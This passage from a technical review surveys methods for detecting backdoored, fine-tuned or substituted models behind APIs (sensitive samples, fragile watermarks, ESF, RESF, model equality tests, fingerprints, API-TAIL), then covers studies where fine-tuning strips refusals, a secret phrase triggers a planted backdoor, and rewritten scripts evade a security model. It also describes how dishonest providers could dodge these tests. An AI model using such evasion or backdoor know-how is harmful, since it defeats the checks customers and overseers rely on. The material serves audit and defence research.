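Only |*g*i(*x*)|² depends on the image. The best image is therefore the one that maximises

sensitivity = Σi |*g*i(*x*)|²

He and colleagues skip the averaging step and treat the squared change in the output as proportional to the squared gradient, which is true only on average. A change to the weights at right angles to all the gradients leaves the outputs the same, to a first approximation, even on a very sensitive image.

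He and colleagues find the image that best reveals a changed model by using squared derivatives similar to those that elastic weight consolidation uses to find the most important weights.

In the one-weight classifier with *w* = 3 and *b* = 0, the sensitivity is highest at the input 0, on the boundary between the two answers. It is 0.125 there, 0.056 at +0.5 and 0.008 at +1.

To build a sensitive sample, He and colleagues start with a real photo and repeatedly adjust its pixels to raise the sensitivity. They clip any pixel that leaves the valid range, and stop when the image has moved a set distance from the original or after 1,000 steps. This takes about three seconds per image. The distance limit keeps the result looking like a normal photo, which matters because a provider who could recognise the test images could answer them with the original model and use the altered one for everything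 else.

### Neurons that hide a change

A single sensitive image can miss some changes. In the one-weight classifier, the score at input 0 is *b* whatever the value of *w*, so that input can never reveal a change to *w* alone.

The same thing happens inside a deep network. A hidden neuron contributes its activation multiplied by its outgoing weight. If the activation is zero for some image, the derivative of the output with respect to that weight is also zero, and a small change to the weight does not affect the output. French's explanation of forgetting relies on the same fact.

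He and colleagues therefore choose a set of images that together activate as many neurons as possible. They generate several hundred sensitive samples, record which neurons each one activates, and pick the image that activates the most. They then repeatedly add the image that activates the most neurons not yet covered. This greedy method may miss the best possible set, but finding that set is impractical for large collections.

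*VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018), an earlier and longer version of the paper, gives an example in which ten images activated 3,296 of 4,096 neurons, or 80.5%. Small changes to the weights leading out of the neurons that stayed inactive would not affect the model's output on any of the ten images.

### Four altered networks

He and colleagues tested the method on four altered networks. One was a face recogniser with a backdoor that responded to a particular pair of glasses. Two were traffic-sign classifiers, one altered to misread stop signs as any other sign and the other to misread them as 100 km/h speed limits. The last was a CIFAR-10 classifier compressed to a quarter of its size, which lowered its accuracy only from 87.59% to 86.94%.

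The test used only the top label for each image, and a change counted as detected if at least one label differed. The last two columns show how many images were needed to keep misses to at most one in 10,000 attempts.

| Change | Missed with 1 sensitive sample | Missed with 3 | Missed with 8 | Sensitive samples needed | Ordinary images needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in face recogniser | 5.93% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 3 | 38 |
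| Stop sign read as any other sign | 12.26% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 3 | 166 |
| Stop sign read as 100 km/h | 2.20% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 3 | 155 |
| Compression | 48.93% | 4.72% | 0.04% | 25 | 252 |

He and colleagues summarise these results as more than 99.95% detection with fewer than ten images. Their own figures for compression conflict. The summary relies on the miss rate of 0.04% with eight images, but in their separate count of images needed, eight only bring the miss rate down to 1%, and reaching 0.1% takes 18. The three attacks on behaviour were much easier to detect, and the claim holds for them with three images.

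Fewer images are needed when the service returns more information. When it returned the three most probable labels instead of only the top one, a single image was enough to detect the backdoor in the face recogniser every time.

Ordinary test images can also reveal a changed model, but it takes more of them. The counts in the table imply that between 5% and 6% of ordinary traffic-sign images got a different label after the attacks on stop signs. A company could have caught both attacks by querying the model with 166 ordinary images. Sensitive samples are more useful when a change affects so few ordinary images that the whole test set might not reveal it.

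### Conditions for the test

The company needs an intact copy of the model to calculate the gradients and record the right labels. If its own copy already had a backdoor, the provider's model would match it and pass the test.

The method raised no false alarms in these tests, because an unchanged classifier gives the same image the same label every time. It could raise them if the provider's hardware rounds numbers differently from the company's, because a rounding difference might change the label of a sensitive sample close to a boundary.

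He and colleagues calculate sensitivity only for the weights in the last layer. They argue that every existing attack changes that layer and that the output depends on it most. But an attacker could freeze the last layer and retrain the earlier ones. Sensitive samples might still detect this, since the last layer would receive different activations, but the calculation doesn't cover the earlier weights. In *Fragile Model Watermark for integrity protection* (2024), Gao, Tang and colleagues object that an owner can't know in advance which weights an attacker will choose.

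An experiment in the 2018 version tested arbitrary changes by adding random noise to 1% of a face recogniser's weights. The noise triggered the alarm more than 95% of the time. But that network had only one layer, so the experiment does not answer the objection.

The test images must also stay secret, because an attacker who obtained them could train the altered model on them directly. He et al. considered an attacker without those images who makes other sensitive samples from the original model and fine-tunes the altered one to answer them correctly. This made the tampering easier to detect, because the extra fine-tuning moved the weights further from the original. For the network altered to misread stop signs as any other sign, the miss rate with one test image fell from 12.26% to 4.82%.

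### Fragile watermarks

A watermark in a model usually helps a developer prove ownership, so it has to survive fine-tuning and compression. A fragile watermark is designed to break when the weights change. *A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking* (Gao, Cheng and Yin, 2024) uses the term for all tests of this kind, both those that alter the model first and those that don't, such as sensitive samples.

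*Fragile Neural Network Watermarking with Trigger Image Set* (2021) takes the second approach. The owner uses a secret key to create a set of special images, then fine-tunes the finished classifier alternately on these and on normal images until it gives each special image its assigned label. If someone later fine-tunes the classifier without the special images, the labels it gives them become unstable. In effect, the owner teaches the classifier a small extra task and relies on catastrophic forgetting to erase it.

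The extra training lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 91.2% to 90.3% when Yin, Yin and Zhang (2022) applied this watermark in *Neural Network Fragile Watermarking with No Model Performance Degradation*. Their own method left the accuracy at 91.2% because it does not change the classifier. Instead, it trains a second network to generate images that the classifier already labels according to a secret key.

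An image generated only to match the key may not reveal a small change to the weights, because the classifier may give one class such a high probability that the label is unlikely to change. One such image had a probability of 0.998 for a single class. Yin and colleagues therefore add a term that penalises uneven probabilities. An image made with this term had a probability of 0.245 for one class and about 0.15 for each of five others, so several classes were close to the most probable one.

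When Yin and colleagues fine-tuned the classifier on its usual training images plus some with a backdoor, many of the generated images changed label within the first pass. At a typical batch size of 128, one pass through CIFAR-10 is about 390 updates, and they checked only once per pass, so the labels may have changed much sooner. The label changes also depended on how strongly they penalised uneven probabilities. With a weak penalty, retraining the last layer for 60 passes changed none of the labels. They compared the 2021 watermark with theirs on accuracy but did not report how soon it would have detected a change.

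In a later method, *Decision-based iterative fragile watermarking for model integrity verification*, Yin, Yin and colleagues (2023) build on the observation that networks repeatedly learn and forget certain images during training. The network's probabilities for these images are unusually even across classes. The researchers adjust ordinary photos until the network gives them similarly even probabilities, which places them near the boundaries between classes.

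They then added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 to all the weights of a CIFAR-10 classifier. This changed the labels of 0.05% of ordinary test images, 2% of the images from the 2022 method, and 70% of the adjusted images. If each label changed independently, a tester would need about 9,200 ordinary images for a 99% chance of seeing a different label, but only four adjusted ones.

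An image near a boundary reveals a change only if the boundary moves past it. In the one-weight classifier, the inputs +0.01 and −0.01 score 0.03 and −0.03. Lowering *b* by 0.05 changes only the label of +0.01, and raising it by 0.05 changes only the label of −0.01. Gao, Tang and colleagues therefore use pairs of images, one on each side of a boundary.

They planted a backdoor in three networks by training them on ten marked images mixed with normal ones. At least one label changed in 92.6% to 99.6% of the pairs, compared with 0% to 3.2% of single ordinary images. The method adds a small layer that reduces the classes to two, so the tester probably needs the model's scores for every class. For services that return only the top label, *SDBF* (2025) analyses how to combine closeness to a boundary with the gradient measure that He and colleagues used.

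### ESF and RESF for language models

A language model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so an unchanged model can give different answers to the same prompt. Comparing a single answer with a recorded one would cause false alarms.

In *ESF* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the model's owner saves the 50 most probable first tokens for each test prompt as the set of acceptable answers. The tester sends the prompt once and raises an alarm if the first token of the reply is not in the set. An unchanged model can't trigger the alarm if the service samples only from the top 50 tokens.

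The prompts come from a simplified version of He and colleagues' calculation. The gradient of a token's score with respect to its output embedding is the vector of final hidden activations, *h*, so a longer *h* means a more sensitive prompt. Bai and colleagues search for token sequences that make *h* as long as possible, which takes much less computation than calculating gradients for every layer. They also argue that sensitivity in one layer rises with sensitivity in the others, and found this pattern in a model with half a billion parameters.

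To combine prompts, they choose one at random and then repeatedly add the prompt whose hidden activations are furthest from those of the prompts already chosen. This distance replaces He and colleagues' count of active neurons.

Bai and colleagues tested five models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters after ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning that planted a backdoor, and compression. One prompt detected between 43.4% and 100% of the changes, and five prompts, each sent once, detected at least 99.2%.

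The search produces gibberish prompts that a provider could filter out. Perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text, averaged about 5.6 million for the test prompts and 20 for normal text of the same length. When Bai and colleagues required more natural prompts, perplexity fell to 66, but the detection rate with five prompts fell to 93.4%. Leaked prompts were useless on their own, because an attacker could train the altered model to keep its old answers to them. Prompts that had not leaked still worked fairly well.

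False alarms appeared when the service sampled more randomly than the owner had allowed for. When it sampled from the top 100 tokens, an unchanged model failed 11.2% of tests with one prompt and, according to the paper, 2.8% of tests with five. The second figure is hard to reconcile with the method, because a single unexpected token raises the alarm and extra prompts can only add chances for such a token to appear.

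Hu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *RESF*, a related method from an overlapping team, send each prompt up to 100 times and examine the spread of answers. They look for prompts on which a small weight change Δ would produce a large KL divergence between the old and new models:

KL ≈ ½ Δᵀ*F*Δ

Here *F* is the matrix of Fisher information for the prompt. Elastic weight consolidation keeps a simplified version of this expression small, while RESF looks for prompts that make it large. Since *F* is too large to calculate, Hu and colleagues use entropy, *H*, which is low when the model is nearly certain of the next token and high when many tokens are plausible. They search for the prompt that maximises

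|gradient of *H* with respect to the weights| − λ*H*

A good prompt therefore has one answer that is almost certain in the original model but easily becomes less certain when the weights change. Low entropy reduces false alarms, but by less than the paper's proof implies. For example, if two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, *H* is 0.69. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the proof's upper bound on the chance of an answer other than the most probable one is then about 6%, but the actual chance is 50%.

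During the test, RESF raises an alarm if a token outside the recorded set appears too early. After 30 queries, it also checks whether the frequencies of the answers fit the original model at some temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks tokens. Changing the temperature evens out or sharpens the probabilities in a predictable way without changing their order, whereas changing the weights can reorder them.

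With five prompts, RESF detected between 96.4% and 100% of the changes, with a false alarm rate between 0.01% and 0.54%. After only ten training steps on data containing a backdoor, it detected the change 98.8% of the time, also with five prompts. RESF can take up to 500 queries, compared with five for ESF.

The original method from He and colleagues did not transfer well. Hu and colleagues adapted it by treating the most probable token as a label. With this version, one prompt detected 15.4% of full fine-tuning runs that planted a backdoor in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Ordinary prompts checked with RESF's procedure detected 23.7%, and RESF's own prompts detected 89.4%.

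Unknown sampling settings remain a problem for all these tests. *DISTDNA* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared 41 language models by their answers to the same prompts. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 changed a model's answers slightly more, on average, than switching to another model from the same family.

### Alarms from harmless changes

An alarm from a sensitive test, like a mismatched digest, can't be used to tell an attack from an official update. He et al. acknowledge this in the 2018 version of their paper and note that the owner has to build new test images after every update. The language-model results show how little the alarm reveals about the kind of change. The table gives the share of altered models that one prompt detected after all the weights were fine-tuned, either on clean instructions or on data that planted a backdoor.

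| Model | ESF, clean | ESF, backdoor | RESF, clean | RESF, backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 95.2% | 92.2% | 78.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.8% | 98.6% | 80.3% | 84.2% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 98.2% | 98.6% | 87.7% | 88.4% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 100% | 100% | 81.8% | 75.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 72.0% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 76.6% |

Clean fine-tuning set off the alarm almost as often as a backdoor, and in two of the ten comparisons more often.

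Counting how many test inputs change label doesn't measure the harm. When Yin and colleagues fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 classifier on normal images in 2023, 80% of their adjusted images changed label at a learning rate of 0.001, and 75% did at a rate a hundred times lower. At a learning rate of 0.000000001, Gao, Tang and colleagues found that none of the ordinary CIFAR-10 images they checked changed label, but 78% of their pairs did. An owner who saw only the pairs might think the model had changed drastically.

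A test could be made less sensitive to harmless changes. *Semi-Fragile Neural Network Watermarking Based on Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a watermark meant to survive accidental modification and break under malicious tampering. According to Gao, Cheng and Yin's survey, the watermark tolerates light processing such as pruning, which removes unimportant weights, and reacts to attacks such as backdoors. They add that it is difficult to choose settings that separate harmless from harmful changes in every situation.

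Even with the right settings, such a watermark can't distinguish changes the owner would accept from changes they wouldn't. A provider may prune a customer's model to save money and do little damage to its answers, but a customer who paid for the full model would still want to know.

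## GPT-4 in 2023 and the detection of changes behind an API

In the summer of 2023, OpenAI offered two dated versions of GPT-4 through its API, one from March and one from June. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked both whether numbers such as 17,077 are prime. The first version of their paper used 500 numbers. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, the March model got 97.6% of them right and the June model got 2.4%.

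This looked like catastrophic forgetting and seemed to confirm a rumour that OpenAI had degraded GPT-4 to save money. OpenAI denied the rumour, and Zaharia confirmed that the paper did not suggest it.

### A test with only one right answer

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so the right answer was always yes. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, they tested 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version almost always called a number prime, and the June version almost always called it composite. Testing only primes makes this change of default answer look like a loss of ability.

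Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to their test. The table compares GPT-4's scores with those of two hypothetical models whose answers don't depend on the question.

| Model | 500 primes | 500 primes and 500 composites |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "prime" | 100% | 50% |
| Always answers "not prime" | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4, March | 97.6% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June | 2.4% | 51.1% |

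On the balanced test, the June version did little better than a fixed answer. It called 98.7% of the numbers composite. (The paper says 99.7%, but the two shares it adds, 49.9% and 48.8%, make 98.7%.)

The March version did much better than a fixed answer would have. If it still got 97.6% of the primes right, its overall score of 84.0% means that it also recognised about 70% of the composites. Narayanan and Kapoor's seemingly contradictory result came from harder composites, none of which had a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from 1,000 to 20,000, where more than half of all composites are even. The March version could spot an even number or one ending in 5. On harder numbers, it often listed the possible factors and then gave an answer without dividing by any of them.

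Most of the fall on the balanced test came from a change in how GPT-4 responded to instructions. The prompt included an instruction to think step by step. GPT-4's answers averaged 638 characters in March but only four in June, because it gave only the verdict. When the researchers left out the instruction, the gap was much smaller, with accuracy of 59.6% in March and 51.0% in June. The pattern was stronger on a second task, counting the happy numbers in a range. With the instruction, accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%, but without it, the paper's figures imply a rise from 27.0% to 32.0%.

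Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, which a model acquires mostly in its long initial training, from behaviour, which later fine-tuning can change with little compute. They found no evidence that GPT-4 had lost any capability. This doesn't establish that it had kept them all, since nobody showed that the June version could still solve these problems with a better prompt. Either way, the change harmed customers whose software relied on the old prompt.

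A balanced test set can also hide a change. If a provider replaced a model that always says "prime" with one that always says "not prime", accuracy on a test with equal numbers of primes and composites would stay at 50%, although every answer had changed. On numbers drawn at random from 1,000 to 20,000, about 11% of which are prime, accuracy would rise from 11% to 89%. Separate scores for primes and composites would reveal the switch whatever the mix of the two.

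### Model equality testing

Accuracy reduces each answer to right or wrong. Other tests compare how often two models give each possible answer, whether or not it is right. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, start from the null hypothesis that, for every test prompt *x* and every possible completion *y*,

probability of *y* from the API = probability of *y* from the reference model

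The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a set of prompts. Gao and colleagues mostly used 25 openings of Wikipedia passages in five languages.
2. Collect about ten completions of each prompt from the API and ten from a trusted copy, with the same sampling settings.
3. Compare completions of the same prompt in pairs, and count the positions at which both have the same token.
4. Calculate the average similarity within the reference set, plus the average within the API set, minus twice the average between the two sets.
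5. Pool the completions, divide them at random into two new sets, and recalculate. The p-value is the share of such shuffles that give a result at least as large as the real one.

Suppose two completions from the reference model match at 12 positions on average, two from the API also match at 12, and one from each match at 9. The result is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If both sets of completions came from the same model, it would be close to zero.

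The calculation can miss some differences because it treats each position separately. One model might write "red car" or "blue bus" equally often, and another "red bus" or "blue car" equally often. The two models never give the same answer, but they use each word equally often at each position, so the expected result is zero. Gao and colleagues accept this weakness because stricter comparisons need far more data. For example, a test that counts only identical completions may find none in a small sample of long texts.

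With ten completions per prompt, the test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real change) of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked versions of five models. When the provider swapped in a different model, power was 100%, except for some pairs within Meta's Llama family, where it was about 75%.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. One service's answers differed from the original Llama model's about as much as GPT-3.5's did. On programming problems, differences in accuracy explained only about 39% of the variation in how much the services' answers differed from the original model's. For example, two services could both fail nearly every problem, one by writing incorrect code and the other by writing nonsense.

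The reference set can also come from the same API at an earlier date. A customer who saved a few hundred of GPT-4's answers in March 2023 could have compared them with new answers in June to test for a change, without having the weights or knowing the right answers.

### The rank-based uniformity test

Sending the same prompt ten times may reveal the test to a dishonest provider, who could forward those requests to the genuine model. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send each prompt only once and use ordinary questions from real users. The null hypothesis is again that the API and the reference model have the same distribution of answers.

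For each prompt, the tester also generates 100 answers with a local copy of the model. The tester then scores every answer, including the API's, based on how far down the local model's list of likely tokens its tokens were, on average. The API answer's rank is the share of the 100 local answers with a lower score, with ties broken at random. For example, a rank of 0.73 means it scored higher than 73 of them.

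If the API runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere among the local ones, so over many prompts the ranks should spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises test measures the departure from an even spread. It sorts the *n* ranks from lowest to highest and calculates

ω² = 1/(12*n*) + Σ*i* [(2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*ᵢ]²

With four prompts, the evenly spaced positions are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Ranks at exactly these positions give ω² = 0.02, while ranks of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 give 0.38. The higher value suggests the API's words are unusual for the reference model, though four ranks are too few for a firm conclusion. Zhu and colleagues used 100 prompts.

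Their test was better than model equality testing at detecting hidden instructions that switch off a model's safeguards. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit compression of two of the three models they tried.

*DiFR* (2025) notes that model equality testing needs only samples of text, while the rank test also needs the reference model's probabilities. Outsiders can therefore use the rank test on models with published weights but not on GPT-4.

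### False alarms from honest providers

Two providers can run identical weight files and still produce different distributions of answers. Different chips and programs add numbers in different orders, which slightly changes the rounding. When two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one the model outputs, and every later token depends on that one. Storing the weights at lower precision causes larger differences of the same kind.

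Sampling settings matter more. In the toy classifier, scores of 2.2 for chicken, 1.0 for cat and 0.3 for dog give probabilities of 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, they give 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. With enough samples, a test that compares distributions will detect this difference, or the effect of a provider's repetition penalty or added instructions, even though the weights are the same.

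Even a formatting change can trigger an alarm. When Zhu and colleagues tested a Mistral model on one commercial service, model equality testing rejected it every time because the service had removed the space at the start of each answer, shifting all the characters by one position. Restoring the space lowered the rejection rate to 21%. The rank test, which was less affected by the missing space, rejected the service in 19% of trials. When only the type of graphics chip changed, the rank test rejected the same model in 6% to 9% of trials and model equality testing in 8% to 14%, when both should have rejected 5%.

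False alarms matter most when few providers cheat. Suppose 10 of 1,000 services have secretly replaced a model, and a test detects all of them but also flags 5% of the honest ones. The test raises about 60 alarms, and about 50 of them are false.

One remedy is to widen the null hypothesis to include settings the tester considers acceptable. In their audit of commercial services, Gao and colleagues accepted Meta's weights at either 32-bit or 16-bit precision, and flagged a service only if its answers differed from both. Someone has to decide which settings are acceptable, and each one added makes it easier for a dishonest provider to pass, so the test loses power.

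### Fingerprints from obscure facts

Fang and colleagues, who found seven inconsistent services among 28, use a signal that depends less on sampling settings. Models agree on well-known facts and answer inconsistently about very obscure ones. Some questions of intermediate obscurity, such as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, help identify a model because it keeps giving the same answer while others often give a different one. The answer need not be right, since a consistently repeated mistake identifies the model just as well.

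To build a fingerprint, the tester has the official model propose obscure numerical facts and asks it about each one several times. The tester keeps only the questions with stable answers and, for most models, also drops those that a small, cheap model answers the same way. The tester then repeats the set on the official model to measure how often its answers contradict the earlier ones. For GPT-5.4, this happened on 1.6% of 317 questions. The tester uses a cautious upper estimate of this rate as the limit for how much disagreement to expect from the official model.

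Finally, the tester asks the suspect service the same questions and counts the answers that don't match. If the limit on mismatches is 5% and there are 300 questions, an honest service should give about 15 mismatches or fewer. The chance that it gives 30 or more is below one in a thousand.

Fang and colleagues applied this to 16 commercial models. They detected all 155 substitutions with a model that was cheaper or in the same price class, and raised no false alarms in the 16 controls, where the service ran the claimed model. Sixteen controls are few, since a test with a 17% false-alarm rate would still raise no false alarms in them about one time in twenty. But another 28 controls, run in September 2026 with new questions, also produced none.

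The figure of 155 excludes 85 cases in which a more expensive model ran under the name of a cheaper one. Fang and colleagues detected 72 of these. A stronger model can often state the facts that the weaker one can, so its answers produce fewer mismatches.

They also compared their method with others under six combinations of added instructions, temperature and retrieved documents. The fingerprints identified all 60 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 30 trials with honest services. Model equality testing also detected all 60 substitutions, but it rejected 29 of the 30 honest services, so an alarm was almost no evidence of a substitution. Those 29 alarms were correct in the narrow sense that the distributions of answers had changed, but the customer wanted to know whether the model had changed.

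The same tolerance lets compressed models pass. None of the nine services running lower-precision copies failed the test, although a paired comparison of individual answers, like the one for image classifiers, detected four of them. Official updates can cause the opposite error, because a tester with an outdated fingerprint could accuse an honest reseller of replacing the model. All 16 models still matched their fingerprints after seven weeks, but after about six months one of the 11 retested models, GLM-5, contradicted its old answers 16.5% of the time, up from 4.2%.

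### API-TAIL and partial substitution

A provider can make cheating harder to detect by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) is designed for this case. It distinguishes partial substitution, which adds a few answers that look strange for the claimed model, from unusual settings, which tend to shift all the answers together.

The method measures how surprising each answer is to a local copy of the claimed model. The surprise of a token is minus the logarithm of its probability, the same calculation as the cross-entropy loss. For a whole answer,

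*z* = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

In the toy example, "dog" has a surprise of 2.30. The probability-weighted average surprise across the three answers is 0.81, and the standard deviation is 0.69, so *z* is about 2.2.

The tester doesn't know the provider's temperature, so they pick the one at which the batch's *z* values add up to almost zero. This removes most of the shift shared by the answers. The tester then counts the answers whose *z* is still above 3. To set a limit for this count, the tester generates honest answers under 16 to 19 plausible settings, finds the count that 95% of honest batches stay within for each setting, and uses the largest of these counts. In one set of tests, the limit was seven answers out of 200.

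The researchers required a false-alarm rate of at most 10% on every honest service, and the highest rate among the 26 services they classed as honest was 6.9%. One developer appears to apply a penalty for repeated words when serving its own model. When the researchers left such penalties out of their list of settings, they flagged that developer's service 26.9% of the time.

They then simulated providers that replaced a tenth of the answers. With 200 requests, the method detected at least 69% of these cases in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and request type, and the median detection rate was 99%. With 400 requests, it detected at least 70% in 14 of the 16 combinations.

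Substitution remained almost undetectable in one case, when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served by its developer and writing long answers. Power never exceeded 7%, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers replaced. The same release was much easier to detect when another company served it, so the serving setup affects how often substitutions are missed, as well as how often false alarms occur.

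The researchers also widened the limits of model equality testing and the rank test to allow for the same list of honest settings. With 200 requests and a tenth of the answers replaced, neither test detected anything. Their normal limits would have made them more sensitive but would also have caused more false alarms.

### Replaced models and fine-tuned models

A substitute model has usually been trained separately, so its answers differ from the original's on many subjects. A fine-tuned model starts from the original's weights and may differ only slightly, so a method that detects substitutes may not detect fine-tuning. Someone who wants to add a hidden behaviour is more likely to fine-tune the original model than to replace it.

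Gao and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 examples at a very low learning rate, then used model equality testing to compare it with the original on Wikipedia prompts. After a single pass of 42 updates, the test had more than 50% power to detect the change. This held even when all the examples were about programming, because the updates also changed how the model continued ordinary text. The interference that causes forgetting can therefore help reveal fine-tuning on a subject unrelated to the test prompts.

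The rank test was more sensitive. Zhu and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune two models on 500 examples each, and the test detected a change within the first pass through the data, about 16 updates. It did better than model equality testing throughout. Like ESF and RESF, it detected fine-tuning on harmless instructions as well as on harmful answers.

In both experiments, the original and the fine-tuned model ran with the same known settings. A customer who doesn't know the temperature or any hidden instructions would need wider limits and could miss changes this small.

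Neither Fang and colleagues nor *API-TAIL* reports a test on fine-tuned copies of the claimed model. Fingerprints might detect fine-tuning that makes a model forget obscure facts, but a change that leaves those facts alone would probably go undetected, as the compressed copies did. *API-TAIL* could miss a fine-tuned model if the provider sends every request to it, because all the answers may then shift slightly together, and the method adjusts its temperature to remove that kind of shift.

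A backdoor is even harder to detect, because the tester can notice it only if planting it also changed the model's ordinary answers. Ordinary prompts, unlike sensitive samples, may miss that change if the attacker has kept it small.

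## Fine-tuned language models whose accuracy does not drop

Developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with crimes, weapons and other serious harm. Tests of general knowledge or mathematics contain no such requests, so a model can stop refusing harmful requests and still score as well as before. Refusal depends on a learned distinction between harmful and harmless requests, which fine-tuning can disturb in much the same way as a classifier's distinction between cats and dogs.

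### Refusals lost after harmless fine-tuning

In an early study, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, both now long out of date. They gave each model 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5, where 5 meant the answer fully carried out the request. They also measured GPT-3.5 Turbo's general ability with MT-Bench, which scores answers to ordinary questions out of 10. The model scored 8.00 before fine-tuning.

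| Fine-tuning data | Harmful requests carried out, before | After | MT-Bench, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 7.46 |
| 10 examples of obedience, none openly harmful | 0% | 87.3% | 6.62 |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% | 31.8% | 6.68 |

Fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples removed nearly all refusals but lowered general ability, as measured by MT-Bench, by only 7%. Fine-tuning on Alpaca removed far fewer refusals but lowered ability more than twice as much. Using MT-Bench scores to judge which model had lost more refusals would therefore have given the wrong answer.

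Qi and colleagues suggested forgetting as one possible cause of the rise in harmful answers after fine-tuning on Alpaca. Adding 250 examples of refusals to the Alpaca data, a form of replay, cut the rate of harmful answers from 31.8% to 21.8%. Adding 1,000 gave 22.1%, still four times the rate before fine-tuning.

Even a direct test of refusals can miss a change. Qi and colleagues trained another version that carried out 4.2% of plain harmful requests, but 63.3% when a secret phrase followed the request.

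More recent models show the same separation between refusals and general ability. In *Accidental Vulnerability* (2026), Pandey, Simko and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on several datasets and attacked each version with three automated methods for bypassing refusals.

| Fine-tuning data | Successful attacks | General knowledge (MMLU) | Mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 68.0% | 75.7% |
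| Ordinary instructions | 20.4% | 67.9% | 75.9% |
| Legal questions | 21.7% | 68.1% | 76.3% |
| Cybersecurity questions | 21.7% | 68.0% | 76.0% |
| First harmful dataset | 42.5% | 67.1% | 75.5% |
| Second harmful dataset | 61.7% | 66.5% | 76.6% |

Fine-tuning on the second harmful dataset more than tripled the success rate of attacks, while the general knowledge score fell by 1.5 points and the mathematics score rose slightly. Pandey and colleagues included the general tests to rule out catastrophic forgetting as the explanation. The rises in attack success after harmless fine-tuning are too small to mean much. The success rates for each attack method are multiples of 1.25%, which suggests 80 requests per method, so a rise of 2.5 points would be two more successful attacks.

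In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found much larger losses from harmless data. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models and gave them plain harmful requests. In 84 versions, compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points. The original Llama 3.1 8B complied with 0.7% of the requests, but after 200 LoRA updates on general or programming instructions, it complied with 34% to 59%. After the same amount of training on school mathematics or medical questions, it complied with at most 1.4%.

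The training settings may explain why Pandey and colleagues saw so little change in the same model. Their learning rate was a quarter of the one Cao and colleagues used, and they stopped training early.

Models may refuse less after fine-tuning because the new data contains few refusals, just as the image classifiers of Mai and colleagues lost classes that were missing from their new data. But mathematics problems contain no refusals either, and training on them weakened refusals in only one of the eight models, so the kind of answer the model learns to give must also matter.

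### Recognising a harmful request without refusing it

A model that stops refusing harmful requests may no longer distinguish them from harmless ones, or it may still distinguish them and answer anyway. To find out which, Cao and colleagues used probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. They trained the probes to recognise harmful requests from each original model's activations, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. Reusing the probes tests whether the original distinction is still in place, since a newly trained probe could have found the information in a different form.

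Harmful requests could still be distinguished from harmless ones at the last token of the request in all 138 versions. In every one, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one at least 99.87% of the time, including a model that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

A few formatting tokens separate the request from the answer, and at the last of these the result was different. Cao and colleagues measured how far apart the two kinds of request were:

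separation = (average score of harmful requests − average score of harmless requests) / standard deviation

In the versions with clearly weaker refusals, the median separation was 38% of its original value, compared with 87% in the others. Harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side. With the original cut-off, the probe missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at this position, compared with at most 3% at the end of the request.

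The probe still ranked the two kinds correctly at least 98.1% of the time, so a new cut-off would separate them again. But a probe shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it to decide whether to refuse.

### A security model that misses rewritten scripts

Fine-tuning can even raise a model's accuracy while making the model easier to fool. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (Fetterman, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B with Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a version trained further on cybersecurity text. Both models had to identify malicious scripts in PowerShell, a language for administering computers. On 74 pairs of malicious and harmless scripts, Foundation-Sec classified every script correctly, while Llama classified 95.3% correctly. The 4.7-point gain came from harmless scripts that Llama had misclassified as malicious.

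Fetterman then took malicious scripts that had been classified correctly and rewrote them without changing what they did.

| Change to the script | Missed by Foundation-Sec | Missed by Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Direct substitutes for commands | 6 of 44 | 0 of 44 |
| Commands assembled while the script runs | 4 of 46 | 0 of 46 |
| Different capital letters | 9 of 63 | 0 of 63 |

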